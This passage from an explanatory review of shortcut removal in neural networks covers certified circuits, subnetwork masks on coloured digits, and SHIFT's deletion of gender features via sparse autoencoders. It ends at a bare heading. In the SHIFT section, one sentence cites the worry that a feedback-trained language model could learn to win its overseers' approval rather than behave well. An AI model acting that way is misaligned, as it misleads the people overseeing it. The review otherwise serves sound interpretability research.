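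The milder failures matter less than their frequency suggests, because when ablation used signals from other prompts, the preferred circuit was worse by only about 1 to 2 points on average. With 100 test prompts, some of those differences could be noise. The test of behaviour also used ablated circuits, so it doesn't show directly what the components do in the intact network. The losses could be much larger with zero ablation. On a task about comparing years, where the researchers made circuits by editing a known one, zero ablation led to the wrong choice in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

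A more basic drawback of using faithfulness for shortcut removal is that a circuit scores higher when it reproduces the network's mistakes. If the network relies on a shortcut, a perfectly faithful circuit does too.

### Keeping only the components that survive changes to the data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tackled the instability directly. To find an image classifier's circuit for a class such as "African crocodile", they

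1. started with 50 images of the class,
2. deleted each image with probability 0.6 and searched for a circuit using the rest,
3. repeated this 1,000 times, and
4. kept a component only if they could be confident that more than 95% of such searches would select it.

They proved that the decisions to include or exclude a component this way stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, if someone makes up to

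$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the images, where $p$ is the deletion probability, $\tau$ is the required share of searches and the brackets mean rounding down. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, deleting or replacing one image. In practice the circuits were more stable than that. Over 40 seeds, two circuits for the same class shared 97.3% of their combined components on average.

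Stability can filter out some spurious features. In the circuit for digital watches, the method dropped neurons that responded mainly to hands and wrists. But a feature that appears in nearly every image of a class will remain after the deletions. If all the cows stand on grass, every search will use images that contain grass, and the method can certify the grass detector along with the rest of the circuit.

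The reported accuracies look like a striking success on shifted images. These are for ResNet-101, a standard image classifier:

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (in-distribution) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
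| ImageNet-C (blurred images) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the network's list of classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

However, circuit accuracy differs from ordinary accuracy. Anani and colleagues find a separate circuit for each class and test it only on images of that class. The crocodile circuit can still output any of the network's classes, but mislabelling other images as crocodiles can't lower its score. A circuit that output "African crocodile" for every image would score 100%, even though its ordinary accuracy over 100 equally common classes would be 1%.

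The comparison with the full network is unfair. The full network has to classify each image, while the experimenter uses the image's label to choose the circuit, such as the crocodile circuit for an image labelled as a crocodile. Choosing the right circuit for a new photograph would require already knowing its class. A fairer test would run every class's circuit on every image, take the class with the highest score, and compare that answer with the full network's.

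The ImageNet-O result adds to the suspicion that the circuits simply favour their own class. None of the network's classes is correct for the objects in ImageNet-O, so the 98% figure can't mean that the circuits recognize them. Comparing certified with ordinary circuits is fairer because both get the same hint, but a circuit can still score higher by losing the neurons that support rival classes.

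Other choices also make the results look better. The in-distribution test reused the images from the search, and the table gives each method's accuracy at the circuit size that did best on that test set. OOD-CV covered only six classes. On a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about 2 points.

The language experiments avoid the problem of the hint, because one circuit has to handle all the prompts for a task. In the hardest one, GPT-2 had to work out which of two people received an object, after extra clauses that hadn't appeared in the prompts used to search for the circuit. The full model was right on 79% of 100 prompts, the ordinary circuit on 85% and the certified circuit on 91%. This is better evidence that leaving components out can improve out-of-distribution accuracy. But these scores come from the settings that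 gave the highest accuracy, and each has a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so the certified circuit's true advantage over the ordinary one could easily be smaller than 6 points.

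## Finding an unbiased subnetwork in classifiers of coloured digits

Nobody controls how often grass appears with cows in a collection of photographs, so it is hard to say how much a classifier gains from detecting the grass. Researchers can get that control by colouring the images in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and choosing how often each colour appears with a particular digit.

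*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the best-known version, which has two colours and two answers. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) sets out the recipe. The experimenter

1. labels the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other,
2. switches the labels of a random quarter of the images,
3. colours each image red or green according to its label, and
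4. switches the colour of some images, only a few in the training data but most in the test data.

Because of the switched labels, a network that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time on both the training and test images. With the usual settings, colour matches the label in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. An ordinary network in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) had exactly these accuracies in training and at test. Colour is easier to learn than the digit and also predicts the training labels better, so any method that only tries to lower the training error should keep relying on colour.

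Other experiments use all ten digits with ten colours and leave the labels correct. If most 7s in the training data are blue, researchers call a blue 7 bias-aligned and a red 7, which is a disambiguating example, bias-conflicting. *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions* (2021) points out that bias-conflicting examples help only if they pair a digit with another digit's usual colour. Otherwise the training data gives the network no reason to disregard colour.

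The designers of a coloured-digit task decide which feature is spurious. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also ran the task in reverse, with colour as the reliable feature and the digit as the misleading one. Removing the colour detector would ruin a network trained for that version.

### A digit subnetwork inside a network that uses colour

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, trained networks on digits in ten colours until they relied on colour. They then froze the weights and learned a mask over them, using examples from the same distribution as the test data, in which colour did not help identify the digit. The resulting subnetwork depended much less on colour than the full network did, though learning the mask may have created some of its ability to classify digits without colour.

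They took this as support for what they call the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a full network contains a subnetwork that can perform better out of distribution than the full network does. The original lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the large network's in-distribution performance when trained alone from the same starting weights.

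Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM). As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the experimenter

1. trains the full network,
2. freezes it and searches for a mask, with a sparsity penalty, and
3. resets the surviving weights to their original starting values and trains them again.

In the oracle form of the method, the search in step 2 uses extra information about the test data, while in the practical form it uses only the training data. The same difference determined which rule the pruned grammar network followed.

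MRM is also not strictly removal, because step 3 trains new weights for the connections the mask keeps, and this training could reintroduce the shortcut.

### What the practical search gains

On ten-colour digits, *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* (2022) measured practical MRM's accuracy at 96.7% in distribution and 81.0% out of distribution, where the paper's own pruning method, SFP, reached 84.3%. The gap was smaller on harder images. Out of distribution, MRM scored 60.7% and SFP 61.0% on objects placed on coloured backgrounds, and 26.7% and 28.4% on objects placed in natural scenes, although both were almost perfect in distribution. *SFP* (2023), a later paper on the same method, reports that adding MRM to other training methods sometimes lowered their accuracy on these harder sets.

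Those other methods use information that ordinary training discards. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of the 2019 paper, needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, and the spurious feature must predict the label more reliably in one than in another. Suppose colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while the digit matches it 75% of the time in both. The best classifier based on the digit is the same in both environments, but one based on colour should be more confident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. IRM adds a penalty that grows as the network's classifier departs from the best one for each environment.

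In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested MRM on top of IRM and compared it with their own method, which limits the number of active weights throughout training instead of pruning afterwards. The table gives percent accuracy on test data where the spurious link is reversed. The digit networks had three hidden layers of either 64 or 640 neurons each, and the object network was a ResNet-18, which has over ten million weights.

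| Training method | Red and green digits, 64 neurons | Red and green digits, 640 neurons | Objects on coloured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.9 | 22.6 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary, sparse throughout | 15.0 | 23.5 | 54.4 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 60.2 | 72.5 |
| IRM, then MRM | 62.0 | 69.3 | 58.4 |
| IRM, sparse throughout | 63.5 | 73.6 | 87.4 |
| Ordinary, on data without the spurious link | 72.6 | 74.5 | 87.9 |

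Sparsity alone had almost no effect, as ordinarily trained networks with few active weights scored within 3 points of those with all weights active. Most of the improvement on the digits came from IRM, which uses information about which environment each image came from. MRM then added 2 to 9 points on the digits but lost 14 on the objects.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss to the order of the steps. A large network can fit its training data using spurious and random features alone, even under IRM's penalty. If it does so before the search begins, the mask may discard the few weights that serve the intended rule, and later training cannot restore them. A limit that applies from the start leaves too little room for all the spurious features, which pushes the network towards the few features that are reliable everywhere. Zhou and colleagues prove this for a linear model with enough data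 and the right limit.

To check whether the digit networks still carried information about colour, they also trained a small classifier to guess an image's colour from each network's internal state, using images where colour and label were unrelated. It was right 89% of the time for IRM, 83% after MRM, and 50% (chance) for the network that was sparse throughout. MRM had clearly not removed the colour information, though the network may not have been using it.

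In *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022) also learned the mask during training, with penalties that favour features useful in several environments. In preliminary tests on coloured digits, this added 2.6 to 4.2 points, whereas switching from ordinary training to IRM had added 32 to 38.

### Why a search on biased data keeps the spurious weights

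Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, argue that a mask search on biased data is unlikely to drop the weights that carry the shortcut. They use a linear classifier that predicts a label $Y$, which is either 1 or −1. One input feature, the intended one, always equals $Y$. Each of $D$ spurious features equals $Y$ with probability $p$, independently of the others. In the training data $p$ is above one half. In the test data it is exactly one half, so the spurious features carry no information about $Y$.

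An example with small numbers shows the problem. Give the intended feature a weight of 1 and each of ten spurious features a weight of 0.5. If $k$ of the ten agree with the label, the score in favour of the right answer is

$$1 + 0.5k - 0.5(10-k) = k - 4.$$

The classifier is wrong when fewer than four agree, and it guesses when exactly four do. With $p = 0.95$, both outcomes are rare, and the error is about one in a million. With $p = 0.5$, fewer than four agree 17.2% of the time and exactly four agree 20.5% of the time, so the error is 27.4% if ties are split evenly. Pruning all ten spurious weights reduces the error to zero at either value of $p$. Pruning therefore lowers the error by 27 points on the test data but by almost nothing on the training data, which is the only data the search uses.

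A search that minimizes the usual loss does worse, because that loss also falls as correct predictions become more confident. If the score is treated as a difference between two logits, the average training loss is about 0.006 with all the weights in place. Pruning the ten spurious weights raises it to 0.31, while pruning only the intended weight raises it to just 0.015. A sparsity penalty strong enough to make the search prune the spurious weights would therefore probably make it prune the intended one first.

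Park and colleagues' Theorem 1 states the argument in general form. Let $\pi_0$ be the probability that the mask keeps the intended weight, $\pi_i$ the probability that it keeps spurious weight $i$, and $\alpha_i$ the size of that weight relative to the intended one. Then

$$\text{training error} \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\left(\pi_0 + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i\pi_i\right)^2}{1 + 4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right),$$

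$$\text{test error} \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi_0^2}{1 + 4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right).$$

Keeping a spurious weight lowers the limit on the training error but doesn't change the limit on the test error. Park and colleagues conclude that a gap between the two is unavoidable.

However, that gap is between upper bounds, and the actual errors can lie anywhere below them. In the example, the bound on the training error is 0.008 with all the weights and 1.67 with the spurious ones pruned, while the true error is practically zero in both cases. The bound on the test error is 1.67 with or without the spurious weights, although pruning them reduces the actual error from 27% to zero. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative, and the example supports the argument better than the theorem does.

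The theorem also depends on how long the network has trained. Park and colleagues show that in this model the intended weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time, while each spurious weight levels off at $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p = 0.95$ that is about 1.47, so once the intended weight passes 14.7 it outweighs ten spurious weights even when all ten oppose it. Ordinary training would fix the problem without pruning, given enough time and data, but this takes longer the closer $p$ is to 1. In a simulation with 15 spurious features and 500 training epochs, the average spurious weight approached the size of the intended weight as $p$ rose to 0.99.

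In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tracked networks as they trained on red and green digits. The networks learned to use colour almost at once, and relied mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images made them rely on colour for longer, while training on smaller batches of examples made them rely on it less.

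To explain this, Li and colleagues treat each training example as a player in a game. An example's strategy is to push the weights towards using either the digit or the colour, and its payoff is how much the update reduces its own loss. They derive that training on all the examples at once mainly strengthens the colour subnetwork, while training on small random batches mainly strengthens the digit subnetwork. This agrees with Liu and Lu's guess that their networks fitted wrong labels early because they were trained on all the examples at once. However, Li and colleagues assume that the network has formed two separate subnetworks early in training, which makes removal easy. They also define the intended feature as one that is always right. In the 2019 version of the task, a quarter of the labels are switched, so the digit is not always right and more training would probably not favour it.

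If colour predicts the label perfectly in training, the network may not contain a subnetwork that recognises digits by shape. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) argues that when two features are equally predictive, a network discards the more complex one, and it lists MRM among the methods that fail in this case.

### Finding the exceptions and giving them more weight

Park and colleagues propose changing the data used in the search. Their Theorem 2 considers a mixture in which each spurious feature is made to disagree with the label with probability $\phi$ and otherwise behaves as before. At $\phi = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$, or about 0.47 when $p = 0.95$, the spurious features become random and the two bounds coincide. In the example with ten spurious features, the error on such a mixture is 27% with all the weights and zero after pruning, so a search on this data should strongly favour pruning.

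Real training data contain few bias-conflicting examples, and usually nobody has marked them. Park and colleagues' method, debiased contrastive weight pruning (DCWP), looks for them with a model that is biased on purpose. It trains a first network with the loss

$$\frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer and $q$ is between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence on the weights by $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.5$, an example that the network gets right with probability 0.9 keeps 95% of its influence, and one at 0.1 keeps 32%. The network therefore concentrates on examples that are easy early on, which are mostly those where colour gives the right answer. The training examples that it still gets wrong serve as the suspected exceptions.

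DCWP then trains the main network in the ordinary way, freezes its weights and learns a mask. To learn the mask, it minimizes the sum of a sparsity penalty, the usual loss with extra weight on the suspected exceptions, and a contrastive term that is lower when a red 7 and a blue 7 have similar internal representations. Finally, DCWP fine-tunes the surviving weights with the weighted loss and the contrastive term, without resetting them.

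Giving rare examples extra weight can fail in a large network because the network can memorize them. Park and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem for a mask search, where memorizing is harder because the weights are frozen, the penalty keeps the mask small, and the search draws a new random mask at every step.

The tests of DCWP used digits in ten colours and Corrupted CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of objects, with each class usually showing one kind of image damage. The test sets were balanced so that the spurious feature did not help predict the class. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over four seeds. DisEnt, the next best method at the lowest share of exceptions, trains on extra synthetic combinations of features.

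| Data | Bias-conflicting share of training data | Ordinary training | MRM | DisEnt | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 62.36 | 60.98 | 86.74 | 93.41 |
| Coloured digits | 1% | 81.73 | 80.42 | 93.15 | 95.98 |
| Coloured digits | 5% | 95.22 | 95.23 | 96.76 | 98.02 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 22.02 | 23.92 | 27.86 | 35.90 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.66 | 47.00 | 49.15 | 56.17 |

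MRM, which searches with the ordinary loss, did no better than ordinary training on the digits, as expected from the argument about biased data. This result supports that argument more strongly than the bounds do. Ordinary training improved quickly as exceptions became more common. It scored 95% when they made up 5% of the data, so any mask could add little.

### How much of the gain belongs to the mask

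DCWP combines pruning with reweighting and further training, so its main results don't show how much pruning contributes. Park and colleagues measured the components' effects separately on coloured digits with 1% exceptions, using a different training algorithm that lowered all the scores.

| Pruning | Extra weight on exceptions in the final training | Contrastive term | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
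| No | No | No | 43.10% |
| Yes | No | No | 50.29% |
| No | Yes | No | 73.20% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 79.28% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 84.79% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.96% |

The full method gained 45 points. Training without pruning gained 36, and the mask added the other 9. Without the contrastive term, the mask added nearly 12. The mask's gains are useful, but most of the improvement came from finding the exceptions and training on them.

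The mask helped least when used alone. In the second row, the search gave exceptions extra weight when choosing what to prune, but the later training did not, and accuracy rose by only 7 points. Perhaps the mask left enough of the colour circuit for ordinary training to rebuild it, though the experiment doesn't show this. None of the rows gives the accuracy straight after pruning, but Park and colleagues plot the network's internal representations at that stage. Images of the same digit had moved closer together although no surviving weight had changed, which suggests that removal itself had an effect.

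MRM resets the weights, while DCWP continues from the trained ones. Even with Park and colleagues' improved search, MRM did worse than DCWP, though much better than ordinary training. The trained weights evidently held useful information about the digits, which was lost when they were reset.

DCWP also tolerates errors in its list of exceptions. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% exceptions, it scored 41.6% using the examples picked out by the biased network, 86% of which were real exceptions. With a cruder way of picking them, only 20% were real, and DCWP scored 36.2%, still slightly above DisEnt's 34.6%.

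### Faces instead of digits

Park and colleagues also tried two datasets of face photographs. In CelebA, the network classifies whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. They measure worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of hair colour and gender.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.02% | 97.80% |
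| DCWP without pruning | 67.85% | 95.89% |
| JTT | 76.80% | 93.98% |
| DCWP | 79.30% | 94.50% |

Pruning raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points here and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. But JTT, which retrains the whole network with extra weight on examples that an earlier network got wrong, came within 2.5 points of DCWP without pruning. Retraining only the last layer would be another natural comparison, since it too leaves most of the trained network in place.

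The task in the other dataset, BFFHQ, is to classify faces as young or old, and age goes with gender in 99.5% of the training images. DCWP correctly classified 98.9% of the test images that fit this pattern (bias-aligned) and 60.4% of those that did not (bias-conflicting). Ordinary training got 52.3% of the bias-conflicting images right, and guessing would get 50%. DCWP also had help in reaching its figures, because Park and colleagues chose which version of the model to report by its accuracy on balanced data, which takes labelled examples of the kind the method is supposed to do without.

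## Deleting gender features from a classifier of biographies

The mask searches on coloured digits worked best when some training images broke the link between colour and digit. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier whose training data had no such exceptions. They trained it to distinguish professors from nurses using short professional biographies, and all the professors were male and all the nurses female. The classifier could get every training label right by detecting either gender or profession, and there were no bias-conflicting examples to give extra weight.

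Marks and colleagues think this could realistically happen. The examples of each class may come from different sources, as when X-rays of sick and healthy patients come from different hospitals. They also cite the worry that a language model trained on human feedback could learn to win its overseers' approval rather than to behave well, because both would earn the same reward in training. In their view, a shortcut is a problem because nobody intended it, no matter how well it predicts the labels.

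For testing, they used a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

The researchers built the classifier from Pythia-70M, a very small language model pretrained on general text, and a linear classifier. They averaged Pythia's internal state over all the tokens in a biography, and the linear classifier turned that average into a score for each profession. They trained only the linear classifier on the biographies, which makes the problem easier in one respect. A network trained from scratch on two perfectly correlated features may never learn the harder one, but Pythia had already learned about nursing and academia from other text.

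### Replacing neurons with readable directions

Marks and colleagues wanted a person to decide what to delete, so they needed parts that a person could understand, which single neurons rarely are. They therefore used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{h} = s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \cdots + s_n\mathbf{d}_n + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}.$$

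Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the internal state, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is one of the dictionary's $n$ directions, $s_i$ is the strength of that direction for this input, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and the error term $\mathbf{e}$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Researchers call the directions features. Training minimizes

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2 + \lambda\,(|s_1| + |s_2| + \cdots + |s_n|),$$

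where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the reconstruction without the error term. The penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given input, and features that are active only occasionally tend to be easier to describe.

In the earlier example of superposition, neurons A and B had outputs of (3.6, 0.2), and no mask over them could separate the two rules. If an autoencoder finds both directions, an experimenter can subtract the shortcut's contribution, 3 × (0.8, 0.6), from the outputs. That leaves (1.2, −1.6), which equals 2 × (0.6, −0.8), the intended rule at its original strength.

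Marks and colleagues trained 19 autoencoders on about 2 billion tokens of general text. One covered the embedding, the first step, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The other 18 covered the attention output, the MLP output and the shared channel in each of six layers. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. The error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the internal states, and nobody can read or selectively delete its contents.

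### The four steps of SHIFT

The researchers called their method SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. The experimenter

1. finds the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data,
2. has a person read each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task,
3. sets the irrelevant features to zero, and
4. optionally retrains the classifier on the same training data.

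In step 1, a feature's effect is the change in the loss when its strength is set to zero. Measuring this directly would require a separate run of the model for each of several hundred thousand features. Marks and colleagues instead estimated it by multiplying the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the feature's strength, by the distance from that strength to zero. This rate can change as the strength approaches zero, so they calculated it at ten points along the way.

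The resulting circuit had 67 features. To judge each one, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for deletion. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

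The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
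| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT raised profession accuracy by 27 percentage points. With retraining, it matched the oracle's average accuracy and came within 3 points of the oracle on the worst-performing group.

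The first two columns also reveal what the deletion did to different kinds of biography. Let $a$ be profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $c$ profession accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the latter groups, an answer that matches the profession never matches the gender, so

$$\text{profession} = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{a + (1 - c)}{2}.$$

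For the original classifier this gives $a$ = 99.3% and $c$ = 24.5%. Deleting the features raised $c$ to 84.5% and lowered $a$ to 92.5%. The oracle's $a$ is 92.4%, so the drop is not a sign of damage. A classifier that ignores gender can't use a clue that happened to be right for the people counted in $a$.

### What the human judge contributes

No method can work out from these training labels that profession is the intended rule. In SHIFT, a person who knows the task supplies that information by judging the features. One judgement about a feature such as "female-related words" applies to every biography that activates it, so a few dozen judgements can replace many labels. Marks and colleagues also used labels from the balanced set, instead of a person's judgements, to find the 55 features in the circuit that contributed most to predicting gender. Deleting those features gave the same profession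 accuracy as SHIFT but did 13 points worse on the worst group.

A person can also specify what to keep. For concept bottleneck probing, the researchers listed 20 relevant words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". They then trained a classifier whose only inputs were measures of how close the model's internal state for a biography was to its internal state for each word. This worked fairly well in Pythia, though not as well as SHIFT.

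The judge can help only if the features are interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the most influential features in the biography task an average interpretability score of 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. (The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.) Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The neuron result in the table is therefore for neurons chosen with balanced labels, which should have been an advantage. However, the comparison may be unfair because removing 55 neurons may remove less than removing 55 features. On a grammar task, fewer than 100 features explained most of Pythia's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

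Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After they adjusted its instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples, its agreement with the human labels reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model often missed a feature's relation to a concept. In SHIFT, missing a feature's relation to nursing could lead the judge to delete part of the intended rule.

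Judging a feature correctly also doesn't guarantee that deleting it will help. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that deleting autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-2-9B reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions while preserving the model's ability to recognize names. But deleting some of the features involved in stereotypes about education increased the bias.

### When the autoencoder misses part of the shortcut

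A person can judge only the features that the autoencoder has found. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) discarded seven-eighths of each autoencoder's features to test what happens when some are missing. Ablation then left the Pythia classifier with 68.2% accuracy on gender and 48.6% on the worst group.

Retraining didn't fix this. It raised worst-group accuracy to 57.1% but left profession accuracy at about 80% and gender accuracy at about 68%. Gender still predicted every training label, so the retrained classifier could use any gender information the ablation had missed. Retraining (step 4) is therefore safe only if the ablation (step 3) has removed nearly all of the shortcut.

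Muhamed and colleagues also tried to improve the full-sized autoencoders by training them further on 8 million tokens of text, retrieved for its similarity to five biographies. Without retraining the classifier, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% with these autoencoders and 76.0% with ordinary ones. After retraining, it was 89.5% and 89.0%, so the better autoencoders helped mainly when the classifier wasn't retrained.

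That 12.5-point gain may be partly due to how they chose the features. They ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set and used profession accuracy on held-out data to decide how many to remove, without a human judge. Their scores for the ordinary autoencoders are identical to those Marks and colleagues got with human judgement, so the comparison may be between two ways of choosing features as well as two kinds of autoencoder.

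Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders, scoring each one by the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on the intended label. For SHIFT without retraining in Pythia, this is (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Karvonen and colleagues tested autoencoders at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of Gemma-2-9B, and removed up to 50 features. Newer designs clearly outperformed the kind Marks and colleagues used, and a single good autoencoder could replace a set with one at every point in the network. Scores with and without the language-model judge correlated at 0.81, so Karvonen and colleagues also offer a faster version without the judge, which chooses features using a classifier trained to predict gender. This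 is convenient for ranking autoencoders, but it requires knowing the shortcut and having labels for it, which SHIFT was meant to avoid.

Scores on this benchmark can also be very low. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) used the faster version on one layer of Pythia-70M and removed the 20 features most related to gender. It compared one large autoencoder with two ways of combining eight smaller ones. In bagging, the eight start from different random weights and the experimenter pools their features. In boosting, each autoencoder learns to reproduce what the previous ones missed.

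| Task | One large autoencoder | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or nurse | 0.047 | 0.021 | 0.066 |
| Architect or journalist | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Surgeon or psychologist | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Attorney or teacher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.029 |

Boosting did best on all four tasks, but even at its best it closed less than 7% of the gap. That would raise accuracy by about 2 points if the gap were the size Marks and colleagues measured. These autoencoders were trained on 100 million tokens rather than 2 billion, and Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 features rather than 55. Either difference could have contributed to the low scores.

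The paper attributes bagging's poor results to redundancy. Eight autoencoders trained on the same internal states find many near-copies of the same gender features, so deleting 20 features may leave other copies in place. The same redundancy could arise within a single large dictionary, so deletion may be incomplete there too.

The features also depend on the random seed. Gadgil and colleagues matched each feature to the most similar one in other training runs, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two directions (1 means identical). The average was 0.27 for large autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.63 for bagging and 0.58 for boosting. Someone who repeats SHIFT with a retrained autoencoder may therefore have to judge a substantially different list of features, even with the same language model and classifier.

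### Ablation and retraining in larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced SHIFT's gradient-based search with a method they call CircuitLasso. It trains a linear classifier directly on the autoencoder features from one layer, minimizing

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that the classifier gives to feature $i$. The penalty pushes most weights close to zero, and the features with the largest remaining weights go to a human judge. The experimenter then sets the features that the judge links to gender to zero.

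CircuitLasso also differs from SHIFT in its classifier's input. After deleting features, SHIFT converts the remaining ones back into the language model's internal state, which still includes the error term. CircuitLasso's classifier takes only the features as input, so gender information in the error term can't reach it.

The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
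|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as SHIFT, and its main advantage is speed. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude the human judge's work, which would probably take longer than either search. Reading 50 or 60 features takes about an hour, even at a minute each.

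With Gemma-2-2B, ablation alone largely stopped the classifier from using gender but didn't make it good at recognizing professions. SHIFT brought gender accuracy down to 51.6%, close to the ideal, but raised profession accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8%. Retraining the linear classifier then raised profession accuracy to 94.2%. The language model's internal state must therefore have already contained enough information about professions, but the original classifier's weights didn't make good use of it once the gender features were gone.

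Part of the problem may be that deleting the features shifts the classifier towards "professor". If those features pushed the average biography towards "nurse", setting them to zero would push every biography towards "professor", and the classifier would mislabel many nurses of both sexes. That would fit a worst-group accuracy far below the average, and retraining could correct it easily. Yin and colleagues don't test this explanation, but replacing the features with their averages instead of zero would be a simple way to check it.

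Retraining would not have worked without the deletion, because training on the same biased labels had produced the original classifier. But after the deletion, retraining produced most of the improvement in Gemma-2-2B, while in Pythia most of it came from the deletion itself. Someone who used SHIFT only to delete features would therefore expect far too much improvement in Gemma-2-2B, the larger model, if they relied on the Pythia results.

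In Gemma-2-9B, almost every method that retrains the classifier or builds a new one scores within about a point of the oracle. A list of 20 relevant words does as well as the best autoencoder method, so researchers can no longer use this task to tell good methods apart.

### Deleting the words instead

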